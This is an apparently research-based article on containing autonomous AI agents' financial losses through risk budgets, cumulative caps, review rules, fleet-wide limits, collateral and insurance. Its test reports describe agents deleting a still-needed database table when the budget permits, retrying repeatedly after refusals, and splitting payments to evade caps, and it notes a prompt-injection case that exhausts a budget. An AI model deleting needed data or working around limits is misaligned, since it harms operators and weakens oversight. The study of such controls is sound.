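1. **Quote.** The program works out what the agent wants to do, finds the safe alternative and calculates the reserve, which is the estimated toll plus a safety margin. Nothing has happened yet.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits the budget, the program sets it aside in one indivisible step and issues a signed permit. If it doesn't fit, the program carries out the safe alternative or escalates.
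3. **Commit.** The part of the system that holds the password checks that nothing relevant has changed since the quote, and then executes the action. If something has changed, the permit is void and the agent needs a new quote.

The last check catches mistakes a budget alone would miss. Suppose the agent gets a permit for a $180 refund, and an employee refunds the same order by phone a moment later. The order record no longer matches the quote, so the program doesn't pay a second time.

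Like Khan's token program, Chen's sets the reserve aside before the action starts, so two agents can't spend the same money. But Chen's program doesn't release the unused part afterwards, even if the action turns out well. This makes sense for refunds, since a mistake may take weeks to discover. However, even a flawless agent eventually runs out of budget, so the operator has to decide when to renew the budget.

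When a request is too garbled to price, the program lists up to five likely meanings and reserves enough for the most expensive one. An operator who instead counted each garbled request as a safe outcome would give an unreliable model a good record. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) cites tests in which the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests about 36% of the time.

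### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the agent takes at most T actions. For each action s, let αₛ be the largest acceptable chance that its extra loss exceeds its reserve, given everything that happened before it. If the αₛ add up to at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, the total extra loss never exceeds the total reserve.

The proof has three steps:

1. Call action s a failure if its extra loss is larger than its reserve. By assumption, the probability of this is at most αₛ.
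2. The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most α. Mathematicians call this the union bound.
3. If there are no failures, every loss is within its own reserve, so the total loss is within the total reserve at every point along the way.

Since all the reserves come out of the budget, the total extra loss also stays within it. The proof doesn't require the failures to be independent, so it holds even when one cause, such as a software fault, affects many actions.

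The guarantee covers only the extra loss compared with the safe alternative. A small payment is its own safe alternative, so its extra loss is zero. If the cap on small payments is $100, fifty wrong refunds of $80 could cost the shop $4,000 without using any of the budget.

### Why the reserves have to be so large

Finding reserves that meet the assumption is the difficult part. If α is 5% and is split equally across 100 actions, each reserve can be too small only once in 2,000 times. Chen suggests setting the safety margin with conformal prediction, which uses the errors of past estimates to find a margin that the next error will rarely exceed. The standard version needs at least 1,999 past examples for a failure rate of one in 2,000. It also assumes that new actions resemble old ones, which may not be true after an attack or a change of model. Chen had not yet checked on fresh data whether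 the reserves meet the assumption.

Payments make this harder because the loss is often either the full amount or nothing. For example, if a $400 refund has a 10% chance of being wrong, a reserve of $99, the risk in the table above, would be too small one time in ten. Only a reserve of the full $400 satisfies the assumption.

For 100 such refunds, the total reserve would be $40,000, although the expected loss is $4,000. If the mistakes were independent, $6,000 would be enough in 96% of cases. But if an attacker could make all 100 refunds go wrong together, the shop could lose the full $40,000. Chen accepts that the program will often block more than it needs to in exchange for the guarantee.

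An operator with little data could reserve the full value of every refund against the risk budget. This requires no estimate of the agent's error rate, but the budget then works just like a cumulative cap.

By contrast, the guarantee in *Foundations* limits the sum of the tolls, which measure risk in advance, not the money the operator loses. Chen also warns that charging for risk doesn't always improve the overall result. For example, if the program blocks a valid refund, the customer may dispute the charge with the bank, which could cost the shop more than the refund.

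### How much authority a budget buys

To compare budgets, Chen uses a curve called the authority frontier. For each budget, it gives the average share of the agent's proposed actions that the program executes:

share released = weight of executed actions ÷ weight of all proposed actions

The weights usually depend on the type of action and the amount of money, so blocking a large refund lowers the share more than blocking a coupon. Allowing a fraudulent refund also raises the share, so a high share is not necessarily good.

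Chen measured the curve in four test environments. The retail and airline tests used published conversations from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Environment | Test data | Budget needed to release 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 30 recorded conversations | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 30 recorded conversations | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
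| Database | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

(One passage in the paper says that the database test did not reach 50% within the range of budgets tested. The same passage gives a maximum of 55%, which fits the figure in the table.)

Releasing half of the authority took 22 times as large a budget for the database as for the refund simulation. Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions are to reverse, from refunds under a fixed cap to a deleted table. This is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on the reserves Chen's program assigned. For example, the program reserved about 6,400 for deleting a table, but the same kind of deletion caused a loss of only $1,350 in a later test.

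The retail and airline results are also limited because the conversations had already taken place. They show which actions each budget would have allowed, but not how the customer or the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

### A static cap against a risk budget

The refund simulation most resembles the shop in earlier sections. Its five scenarios are a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud with no goods returned, a small goodwill coupon, an address change and a request to delete an account. The loss includes assumed costs for refusing honest customers and for paying wrong refunds.

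| Limit | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Static cap on each action | 74.7% | $287 |
| Risk budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Risk budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Risk budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The risk budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the static cap and had about half the loss. The static cap blocked a quarter of the authority but lowered the loss by only 5%.

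This is weak evidence that risk budgets beat static caps in general. There are only five scenarios, so a different decision in one could change the comparison. Chen reports only one static cap, and a better-chosen cap might have come much closer to the risk budget's result. The dollar losses are also assumed rather than measured in a real shop.

The table shows how an operator could choose a budget. Raising the budget from 200 to 400 releases another 23% of the authority and adds $10 to the loss, while raising it from 400 to 700 releases only another 14% and adds $95. A budget of 400 is therefore better than 700 unless the extra 14% is worth more than $95 to the shop.

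An operator can't choose a budget from the loss alone, because the loss is lowest at the smallest budget shown. Chen included the loss from refusing honest customers so that a system that blocks everything wouldn't look best, but that loss seems to have been too small to change how the budgets ranked. The operator still has to add the value of the work that a larger budget lets the agent complete.

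### A small increase that quadrupled the loss

In the database test, three models attempted each of four tasks 30 times with no limits. Chen recorded what they tried to do and replayed the same 360 runs at different budgets, so the models' random variation can't explain the differences between budgets.

| Budget | Mean loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
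| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, more than quadrupled the mean loss, because deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,400 and so became possible only at the higher budget. Similarly, in the airline test, raising the budget from 500 to 750 made bookings possible, and Chen's estimate of the loss rose 14-fold.

An operator who raises a budget in small steps may therefore see good results for months and then a sudden large loss. Before each increase, the operator should list the actions that the new budget would allow for the first time. A large enough budget covers any price, which is another reason to limit actions like deleting a table by count and not by price.

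### What the models did after a refusal

Chen also ran a live test of three models on a real database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. The other was to clean up rows marked as out of date, some of which they should have kept. Each model attempted each task five times at each setting.

With a budget of 500, the program prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. This shows that the program enforced its limits, but it is little evidence of the quality of the reserves. Both harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,000, so a budget of zero would have worked equally well. In one of the runs, a call to the model failed.

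With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in only two. The budget allowed the deletion every time, but DeepSeek didn't always propose it.

The next table shows how many more actions needing a reserve each model proposed, on average, after the program had refused one.

| Model | Removing the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
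| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

All three models usually tried again. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator can't safely predict an agent's behaviour on one task from its behaviour on another. With only five runs each, the averages are uncertain. The models were also older, and two were small, so the stronger agents available by late 2026 may behave differently.

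An agent that keeps retrying also takes up staff time. When the program escalated refusals to a human, gpt-5.4-mini caused an average of three escalations per attempt to remove the table. At $6 each, those escalations would cost $18 for a single decision, unless the program held the later requests until staff had made it.

### Why splitting doesn't lower the price

A per-action price has the same weakness as a per-action cap, because an agent can divide a large action into small ones. Chen solves this by pricing the running total. Let E be the total refunded so far within an aggregation boundary, such as one customer over 30 days. Let Φ(E) be the total reserve required for E dollars, where Φ(0) = 0 and Φ never falls as E rises. Each refund uses only the increase:

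reserve for a refund of x = Φ(E + x) − Φ(E)

Suppose a customer with no earlier refunds gets three, of a, b and c dollars. The total reserve is:

[Φ(a) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(a + b) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(a + b + c) − Φ(a + b)] = Φ(a + b + c) − Φ(0)

Φ(a) and Φ(a + b) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. This holds for any number of refunds, so the total reserve depends only on the starting and final totals. Splitting a refund within the boundary therefore does not reduce the total reserve, which is Chen's no-splitting theorem.

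One of the theorem's two important assumptions is that the program records each refund before it prices the next one. If several agents work at once, this requires a lock like the one in Khan's tests.

Second, the risk must depend only on the total, not on how the agent reached it. Ten $50 refunds within a minute may be a sign of a loop, which would make them riskier than one $500 refund. The formula assigns both the same risk, so the operator still needs a velocity rule.

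A rolling time window can also miss small amounts that add up slowly, because older amounts drop out of the total. If the first $50 in any 30 days doesn't count against the budget, giving a customer a $50 coupon every five weeks never uses any of the budget, although the coupons add up to about $520 a year.

### Ten coupons and one refund

Chen tested the problem with a $500 refund and a budget of 500. As a single payment, the refund needed a reserve of 675, so the program blocked it. But ten $50 coupons were each below the cap for small payments and needed no reserve, so all $500 went out.

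Chen then replaced the free small payments with a price on the customer's running total:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below $50

The single refund still uses 1.5 × 450 = 675 of the risk budget. The first coupon uses none and the other nine use 75 each, which also totals 675.

| Coupon | Customer's total | Reserve for this coupon | Total reserve | Result with a budget of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
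| First | $50 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Second | $100 | 75 | 75 | Passes |
| Seventh | $350 | 75 | 450 | Passes |
| Eighth | $400 | 75 | 525 | Blocked |

The program would block the $500 refund completely, but it still lets through seven coupons worth $350 in total. Chen added a rule for bundles to prevent this. Before paying the first coupon, the program calculates the reserve for all ten. That reserve is 675, which is over the limit of 500, so the program pays none of them.

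The bundle rule is less important for limiting losses than it seems. Under the same formula and budget, a single refund of up to $383 would pass, so splitting a claim gets the customer no more than a smaller request would. The rule matters when a partly completed action is worse than none, as when Citigroup bought shares for a client without making the matching sale. It also lets staff see a suspicious $500 claim before any money is paid out.

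### When the program can recognise a bundle

The bundle rule works only if the program can detect the later coupons before it pays the first one. This is easy if the agent submits a complete plan or sends all ten requests at once. The program can also use the shop's records. If a customer returns three items from one order, the program can calculate the total refund from the order before the agent requests anything.

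It can't detect a bundle when the requests arrive one at a time and nothing connects them in advance. Even the agent may be unable to predict that the customer will complain again tomorrow. Chen's test didn't have this problem because the program received the coupons as a group.

The operator could make the agent state the total at the start of each case and escalate anything above it. The operator could also hold small payments for an hour and then price them together. If the ten coupons arrived within that hour, the program would price the full $500 before paying anything. Customers would wait slightly longer, and someone who spread the requests over a week could still get $350.

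### Checking a running total instead

A simpler defence is a verifier, a separate program that keeps running totals across the agent's turns and checks each action before it runs. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe one that can enforce rules such as requiring approval before a refund and limiting its amount. It decides without a language model, so the same actions always get the same decision. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested a similar check that blocked split transfers once their total would have passed a daily limit of 500. But such a limit doesn't separate the right actions from the wrong ones. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a planted instruction uses up the budget first, and the program then blocks the agent's real reply.

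For an agent that only pays refunds, a verifier does nearly everything that Chen's price does. A budget of 500 with the coupon formula has the same effect as a cumulative cap of about $383 per customer, which is much easier to explain to staff. Risk pricing is more useful when one budget has to cover refunds, emails and database changes, or when some refunds are clearly riskier than others. Even then, the operator needs enough data to estimate the difference in risk.

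### Accounts that nobody has linked

The no-splitting theorem applies only within one aggregation boundary. In Chen's example, $1,000 of refunds is divided into ten $100 payments, each under a separate boundary. If the first $100 under each boundary is free, the total charge is zero. If the program instead adds the payments together and charges half the total, the charge is $500.

The program can add them together only if it can detect that the same person or company controls all ten, so synthetic identities would still get around it. The shop therefore also needs a cumulative cap on refunds to all customers combined, which works even when the program can't link their accounts. But a fraudster who reaches this cap also blocks refunds to honest customers until someone investigates.

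Chen's June paper also leaves open what happens if the operator can choose the examples used to set the reserves. A software company that wants its agent to look safe could pick easy refunds, and the reserves would be too small for difficult ones. Chen suggests that the contract require a separate random sample for setting the reserves. A shop that buys such an agent should draw the sample from its own refunds and have its own staff check it.

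## Estimating an agent's losses from its logs

An operator has to estimate an agent's likely losses to price its actions, as in Chen's risk budget, or to choose a cap. A new agent has no history of losses, but its logs list every tool it uses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn such a log into an expected loss in dollars. The method was designed for insurers, but an operator can also use the estimate to decide which actions a person should review.

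### Scoring an action

One of their examples is a coding agent that fixes how a program reads dates and then converts the records in a company's live database. In the ten steps of the log, the agent reads files six times, edits the program, runs a test, converts the records and checks the result. Each step gets a score based on five factors. The table shows the values for the conversion.

| Factor | What it measures | Value | Weight for coding work |
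|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility (α) | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the rest |
| Reach (β) | How many files, records or services it affects | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty (γ) | How unsure the agent is | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing (δ) | How far into the run it comes | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution (ε) | How clearly the log ties a loss to the agent | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In words, the score is irreversibility times a weighted sum of the other four factors. In symbols:

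r = α × [w₁ × S(β) + w₂ × γ + w₃ × δ + w₄ × ε]

S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns the reach of 0.85 into 0.70, so the conversion scores:

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

Reading a file has an irreversibility of zero, so it always scores zero. A sent email has an irreversibility of 0.80, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00.

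Including attribution in the score makes sense for an insurer, which pays only for losses the customer can prove. An operator loses the money whether or not the loss can be proved, and under this formula an agent with poor logs would look safer. For financial work, attribution makes up half of the total weight. An operator who uses the score to set limits should therefore fix attribution at 1. Timing is also confusing, because the formula scores later actions higher, while the labelling guide says earlier irreversible actions deserve more weight.

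A simpler score may do almost as well. In a simulation, the full score ranked tasks by risk with a correlation of 0.948, and a version with only irreversibility and reach had a correlation of 0.921. Without irreversibility, the correlation fell to 0.751.

### From a score to dollars

The method then takes three more steps:

1. Combine the scores into one figure for the whole run: R = 0.6 × the average score + 0.4 × the average of the worst 20% of scores.
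2. Convert R into a probability of failure: p = S(6R − 3).
3. Multiply p by the amount at stake.

In the example, only the edit (0.081) and the conversion (0.621) score above zero, so the average over ten steps is 0.070. For the second part of R, Xu and colleagues use the worst single score, 0.621. This gives R = 0.290 and p = 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

However, the worst 20% of ten steps is two steps, and their average is 0.351. Using that average lowers p to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The example automatically stops irreversible actions once p passes 15%, so the program stops the conversion if it uses the worst single score, which puts p at 22.6%, but allows it if it uses the average of the worst two.

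Harmless steps also lower the score. If the agent had read 90 more files, the stated formula would put p at about 5%, even though the conversion would be just as dangerous. An operator should therefore judge each risky action by its own score.

The numbers 6 and −3 are defaults. An operator should replace them by fitting the curve to runs whose outcomes staff have checked. With the defaults, the estimated chance of failure is 4.7% even for an agent that has only read files. In customer service, more activity may not mean more risk. In a small trial, Xu and colleagues found that agents could fail after few actions because the rules had blocked them from acting.

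### When a review pays for itself

Let L be the expected loss if an action runs without review, L′ the expected loss after a review, and K the cost of the review. Skipping the review costs L on average, and doing it costs L′ + K. The operator should therefore review the action when:

L − L′ ≥ K

If reviewers catch a share c of mistakes, the loss avoided is c × p × the amount at stake, where p is the probability of a mistake. Suppose reviewing a refund costs $6 and catches 90% of mistakes.

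| Refund | Chance that it is wrong | Expected loss avoided | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, ordinary | 2% | $1.44 | No |
| $400, ordinary | 2% | $7.20 | Yes |
| $20, flagged for fraud | 15% | $2.70 | No |
| $80, flagged for fraud | 15% | $10.80 | Yes |

The rule also gives a per-action cap. A review pays for itself when the amount is at least K ÷ (c × p), which is $333 for ordinary refunds and $44 for flagged ones. A single cap of $100 would be too low for ordinary refunds and too high for flagged ones.

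Many operators would instead write a fixed list of dangerous tools and review every use of them, which is the best choice only when the type of tool already determines how much a review would save. A refund agent uses the same tool for every refund, so such a list would send either all refunds to staff or none.

If the operator reviews only actions whose expected loss exceeds the cost of review, they would skip a $6 review of an action with a 0.01% chance of losing $50,000, because the expected loss is $5. The operator therefore still needs a fixed cap for rare large losses.

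### Results on coding logs

Xu and colleagues compared the review rule with a fixed list covering deletions, database changes and financial actions. They tested both on 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of recorded runs by coding agents.

| Method | Runs reviewed | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Fixed list | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Recommendations from a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
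| Review rule | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The rule lowered CVaR95 by 72% and required fewer reviews than the list. But nobody observed these dollar losses. The next table separates the real parts of the tests from the assumptions.

| Part of the tests | Source |
|---|---|
| The coding agents' actions | Real logs |
| The customers | Assumed, with average assets of $2,000 to $250,000 |
| The average loss from a failure | Assumed, from $4,100 for document work to $501,000 for financial work |
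| The cost of a review | Estimated from wages, at $20 to $220 |
| The share of the loss a review prevents | Assumed |

The researchers checked the scale of the losses against 31 public events, which ranged from an $812 dispute over an Air Canada chatbot's advice to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payments company. Such a wide range is of little use for estimating the average loss from an agent.

The comparison also favours the review rule, because it uses the same estimates to choose which runs to review and to calculate how much each review saves. A fairer test would measure the losses separately, for example by having engineers work out the damage from each run.

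A second test measured how accurately the method could set insurance premiums for 25,000 simulated tasks. A single premium for everyone missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the method. The comparison is weak because the average loss from a failed financial task was more than 100 times that from a document task. The simulation also generated each agent's actions from its true probability of failure plus a little noise, which made that probability easy to recover.

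Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. However, unlike the second rater in Khan's study of budget overruns, the second expert could see the suggested labels and may have tended to agree with them. The experts fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

The most informative test measured how well the method could predict which of 5,000 real coding runs would fail. The method scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.637, which means that if one failed run and one successful run are picked at random, the failed run has about a 64% chance of having the higher risk score. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. A neural network trained on the order of the tool calls scored only 0.676.

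The published formula may perform even worse than the AUC of 0.637 suggests, because the score R had an AUC of only 0.548 by itself. Converting R into a probability, as in step 2, doesn't change the order of the runs when a higher R means more risk, so it can't raise the AUC. The model that reached 0.637 presumably used more information than the formula includes. A failed task can also be harmless, and an agent may delete something important while completing its task. I would use these scores to decide which runs staff should check first, but I wouldn't set a dollar cap from them until staff had compared them with the operator's own losses.

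### Copies that fail together

If a faulty model update breaks every copy of an agent at once, running more copies doesn't average the losses out. Let q be the probability of a shared failure, M₁ the average loss per copy when it happens, and M₀ the average loss per copy otherwise. With N copies:

variance of the average loss per copy = V ÷ N + q(1 − q)(M₁ − M₀)²

V is the variance from each copy's own luck. Adding copies shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged.

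Suppose each copy loses $100 in a normal month, with a standard deviation of $300, and there is a 1% chance of a bad update that would raise the average loss to $5,000 per copy. The second term is 0.01 × 0.99 × 4,900² = 237,699, and its square root is $488.

| Copies | Standard deviation per copy, separate failures | Standard deviation per copy, shared failure | Total loss in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
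| 1 | $572 | $572 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $181 | $497 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $57 | $488 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | $18 | $488 | $5 million |

If the company has less than $5,000 available per copy, it will run out of money about one month in a hundred, no matter how many copies it runs.

Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a defect in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. It compares this with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world.

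An operator's main protection is a fleet-wide cap, which can be far lower than the sum of the individual caps on each copy of the agent. Suppose each of 100 copies refunds an average of $300 a day but needs a cap of $1,500, because several large returns sometimes reach the same copy. The individual caps add up to $150,000. If each copy's daily refunds have a standard deviation of $300 and vary independently, the fleet's total averages $30,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. A fleet-wide cap of $40,000 would rarely interfere, and it would cut the largest possible daily loss by 73%. But refunds rise across all copies in a busy season, so the operator should also check the cap against its busiest day.

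The operator can also reduce the loss from a bad update by applying it to five copies first. If staff notice the fault before updating the rest, the loss in the example is about $25,000 instead of $500,000. This requires the model provider to let customers choose when to switch versions.

### Collateral as a limit

An agent's provider may have little to lose when the agent makes a mistake on a customer's job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules that makes the provider share the risk. For jobs such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee, a third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work.

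Escrow isn't enough when the agent handles the customer's own money, because the money may be gone before anyone checks the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, who promises to repay covered losses in return for a premium. The underwriter can also require collateral, which the provider may forfeit if the job fails. Hua and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

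1. The customer puts the $2 service fee into escrow.
2. The underwriter asks the customer for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
3. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10 to the agent.
4. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator checks the receipt against the signed agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back. If it failed, the customer gets the fee back and can claim for the lost money.

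Collateral limits how much customer money the provider's agents can hold at once. If a provider has $10,000 available and must put up half the value of each job, its agents can hold at most $20,000. This cap applies to the whole fleet because all the copies draw on the same $10,000. It also falls after a loss, because forfeited collateral leaves less for the next job.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs with a typical value of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs. Providers accepted 90% of very small demands but only 10% of demands for the full value of the job. If the provider refused, the customer went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled otherwise. The table applies these rules to a $1,000 job, using one of the study's collateral settings and a 10% margin for the underwriter.

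| Chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Chance that the job is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $45 | 12% |
| 20% | $500 | $110 | 25% |
| 40% | $881 | $52 | 40% |

The riskiest job has a lower premium than the middle one because the collateral covers most of the loss. The collateral requirement therefore does more than the premium to stop risky jobs. It also stops some jobs that would have succeeded, since a job with a 40% chance of failure would still usually succeed.

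With no margin and perfect risk estimates, customers bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. With a margin of 100%, they bought cover for only 12.6%, and losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't subtract the premiums customers paid, so they overstate how much customers benefited. In most of these tests, requiring collateral reduced failures by 15% to 20%.

The underwriter lost $1,412 when it charged no margin. Hua and colleagues conclude that a margin is necessary, which is sensible, but their premium formula breaks even on average without one, so the loss was probably bad luck. A more worrying loss, of $67,483, came from an underwriter that failed to identify any of the risky jobs. Its low premiums raised the share of customers buying cover to 82%, so strong demand for cheap cover doesn't show that the price is right.

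All the probabilities in the simulation are invented, including how often providers accept a demand for collateral. The standard's override also weakens collateral as a cap, because a customer can sign a waiver and release the money without it. A separate cap on these uninsured jobs would fix this.

Xu and colleagues argue that premiums of this kind are too low. For the database conversion, they calculate a premium of $3,732 against an expected loss of $6,453. But the provider's collateral would pay part of that loss, so the premium doesn't need to cover all of it. They argue more convincingly that a premium should include a charge for rare large losses. In their simulation, premiums without this charge covered the claims from a single period, such as a year, at most 4.5% of the time, while premiums with a heavy charge did so 79.8% of the time.

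### What an insurance policy adds

Insurance can repay a loss, but it doesn't stop the agent from causing one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, more accurate premiums didn't change CVaR95 (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases) until the operator also reviewed risky actions.

An operator's insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI losses from their policies in 2026, and specialist cover is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that most insurers have not declared a position on AI losses. Before relying on an old policy, an operator should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers an agent's mistakes. CSIS notes that some policies cover the actions of a "user", which may mean only an employee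 or contractor.

Even if an insurance policy covers agents, the operator still bears part of the loss. Suppose a shop has a deductible of $2,000 and a policy limit of $20,000. If a shared failure costs $60,000, the insurer pays $20,000 and the shop pays $40,000. If a fleet-wide cap had limited the loss to $22,000, the shop would have paid only the $2,000 deductible.

That cap is safe only for losses the policy clearly covers. Xu and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude many losses caused by planted instructions and reassess the risk after a major model upgrade. Planted instructions and upgrades can both affect every copy of the agent at once, so the shop should set the fleet-wide cap at an amount it could afford to lose if the insurer refused to pay.

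## Setting the limits of a refund agent, step by step

An operator can copy the structure of the limits that banks, brokers and governments use, but few of their numbers. The table compares the main cases. The window is the period over which value counts toward each limit.

| Limit | What it covers | Unit | Window | Basis for the number | Static or adaptive | How people or programs got past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
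| European contactless cards | Payments without a PIN | Euros or number of payments | Since the last PIN | Regulators' judgement | Static | A thief can use up the allowance before needing a PIN |
| European low-risk online payments | One payment without authentication | Euros | One payment | The provider's fraud rate over 90 days | Adaptive | Authenticated payments can hide high fraud among exempt ones |
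| Credit cards | Debt | Dollars | At any time | Credit score and expected profit | Adaptive | Bust-out fraud |
| Knight Capital | Unmatched trades | Dollars | At any time | Knight's own choice | Static | No software enforced it |
| Citigroup's hard block | One order | Dollars | One order | Citigroup's own choice, far above normal orders | Static | 291 huge orders each stayed below it |
| Ronin bridge | Withdrawals | Ether or USDC | One withdrawal and one day | Ronin's own choice | Static | Withdrawals stopped just short of human review |
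| Cash reports | Cash in or out | Dollars | One business day at one bank | The Treasury's 1972 figure | Static | Customers split deposits across days, banks or people |
| Government purchase cards | One purchase | Dollars | One purchase | Legislation | Static | Staff split purchases and, after the $1 limit, obtained exceptions |
| Token budgets tested by Khan | Model costs | Cents | One run | The experimenter's choice | Static | Some software checked only after each call, and sub-agents spent at the same moment |
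| Chen's risk budget | Estimated risk of actions | Reserve units | One aggregation boundary | The operator's choice | Static | Nobody had linked the accounts |

Only the European online rule and credit cards tie the limit to measured losses or profits. Most entries in the last column involve amounts that the limit did not add together, so the shop should choose what each limit adds up as carefully as it chooses the limit's size.

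Published guidance for AI agents doesn't supply the numbers either. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent grows, but doesn't define "large". AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives no amounts, but sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, gives the example of requiring approval for payments above a set amount, which the organisation chooses.

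One case study in the Singapore framework comes closer to a method. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. This works well for payroll because the company knows the right total in advance, whereas a shop has to estimate tomorrow's refunds.

### An invented shop

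All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, spread over 12 hours, and its agent can pay all of them. When the agent pays a refund wrongly, the shop recovers only 20% of the money.

| Refund | Requests per day | Total value | Share paid wrongly | Loss per wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 800 | $16,000 | 1% | $16 |
| $100 | 150 | $15,000 | 1% | $80 |
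| $400 | 40 | $16,000 | 2% | $320 |
| $2,000 | 10 | $20,000 | 3% | $1,600 |

An employee can review a refund before the agent pays it. Each review costs $6 and catches 90% of errors. The owner could absorb a loss of $20,000 from a single incident.

### The per-action cap

To apply Xu and colleagues' review rule, the shop calculates how much refunds of each size cost it per day, with and without reviews. With reviews, the shop still loses 10% of what it would lose without them.

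| Refund | Daily cost without review | Daily cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 800 × 1% × $16 = $128 | 800 × $6 + $12.80 = $4,812.80 |
| $100 | 150 × 1% × $80 = $120 | 150 × $6 + $12 = $912 |
| $400 | 40 × 2% × $320 = $256 | 40 × $6 + $25.60 = $265.60 |
| $2,000 | 10 × 3% × $1,600 = $480 | 10 × $6 + $48 = $108 |

Each policy combines figures from the two columns.

| Policy | Sum | Cost per day |
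|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $4,812.80 + $912 + $265.60 + $108 | $6,098 |
| Cap of $100 | $128 + $120 + $265.60 + $108 | $622 |
| Cap of $400 | $128 + $120 + $256 + $108 | $612 |
| No cap | $128 + $120 + $256 + $480 | $984 |

Reviewing everything costs six times as much as having no cap, mostly because of the $20 refunds. Reviewing the $2,000 refunds saves money, since $60 of staff time prevents $432 of losses.

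The $100 and $400 caps differ by less than $10 a day in expected cost. Which one is cheaper depends on whether the error rate for $400 refunds is above or below 2.08%, the rate at which a review pays for itself. The shop assumed 2%. To tell the two rates apart reliably, it would need about 108,000 reviewed cases, which would take more than seven years at 40 a day. That is too long to wait, so the shop should compare the caps by their losses on bad days instead.

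| $400 refunds only | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily cost | $256 | $266 |
| Average cost on the worst 5% of days (CVaR95) | About $990 | About $580 |
| Cost of a four-hour fault that makes every payment wrong | About $4,270 | About $510 |

The CVaR figures are calculated as if errors were independent, and the last row shows what happens when they are not. For about $10 a day, reviews save the shop roughly $410 on its worst ordinary days and more than $3,700 during a fault. If such a fault happens more than about once in 400 days, the $100 cap also costs less on average. The shop therefore chooses the $100 cap.

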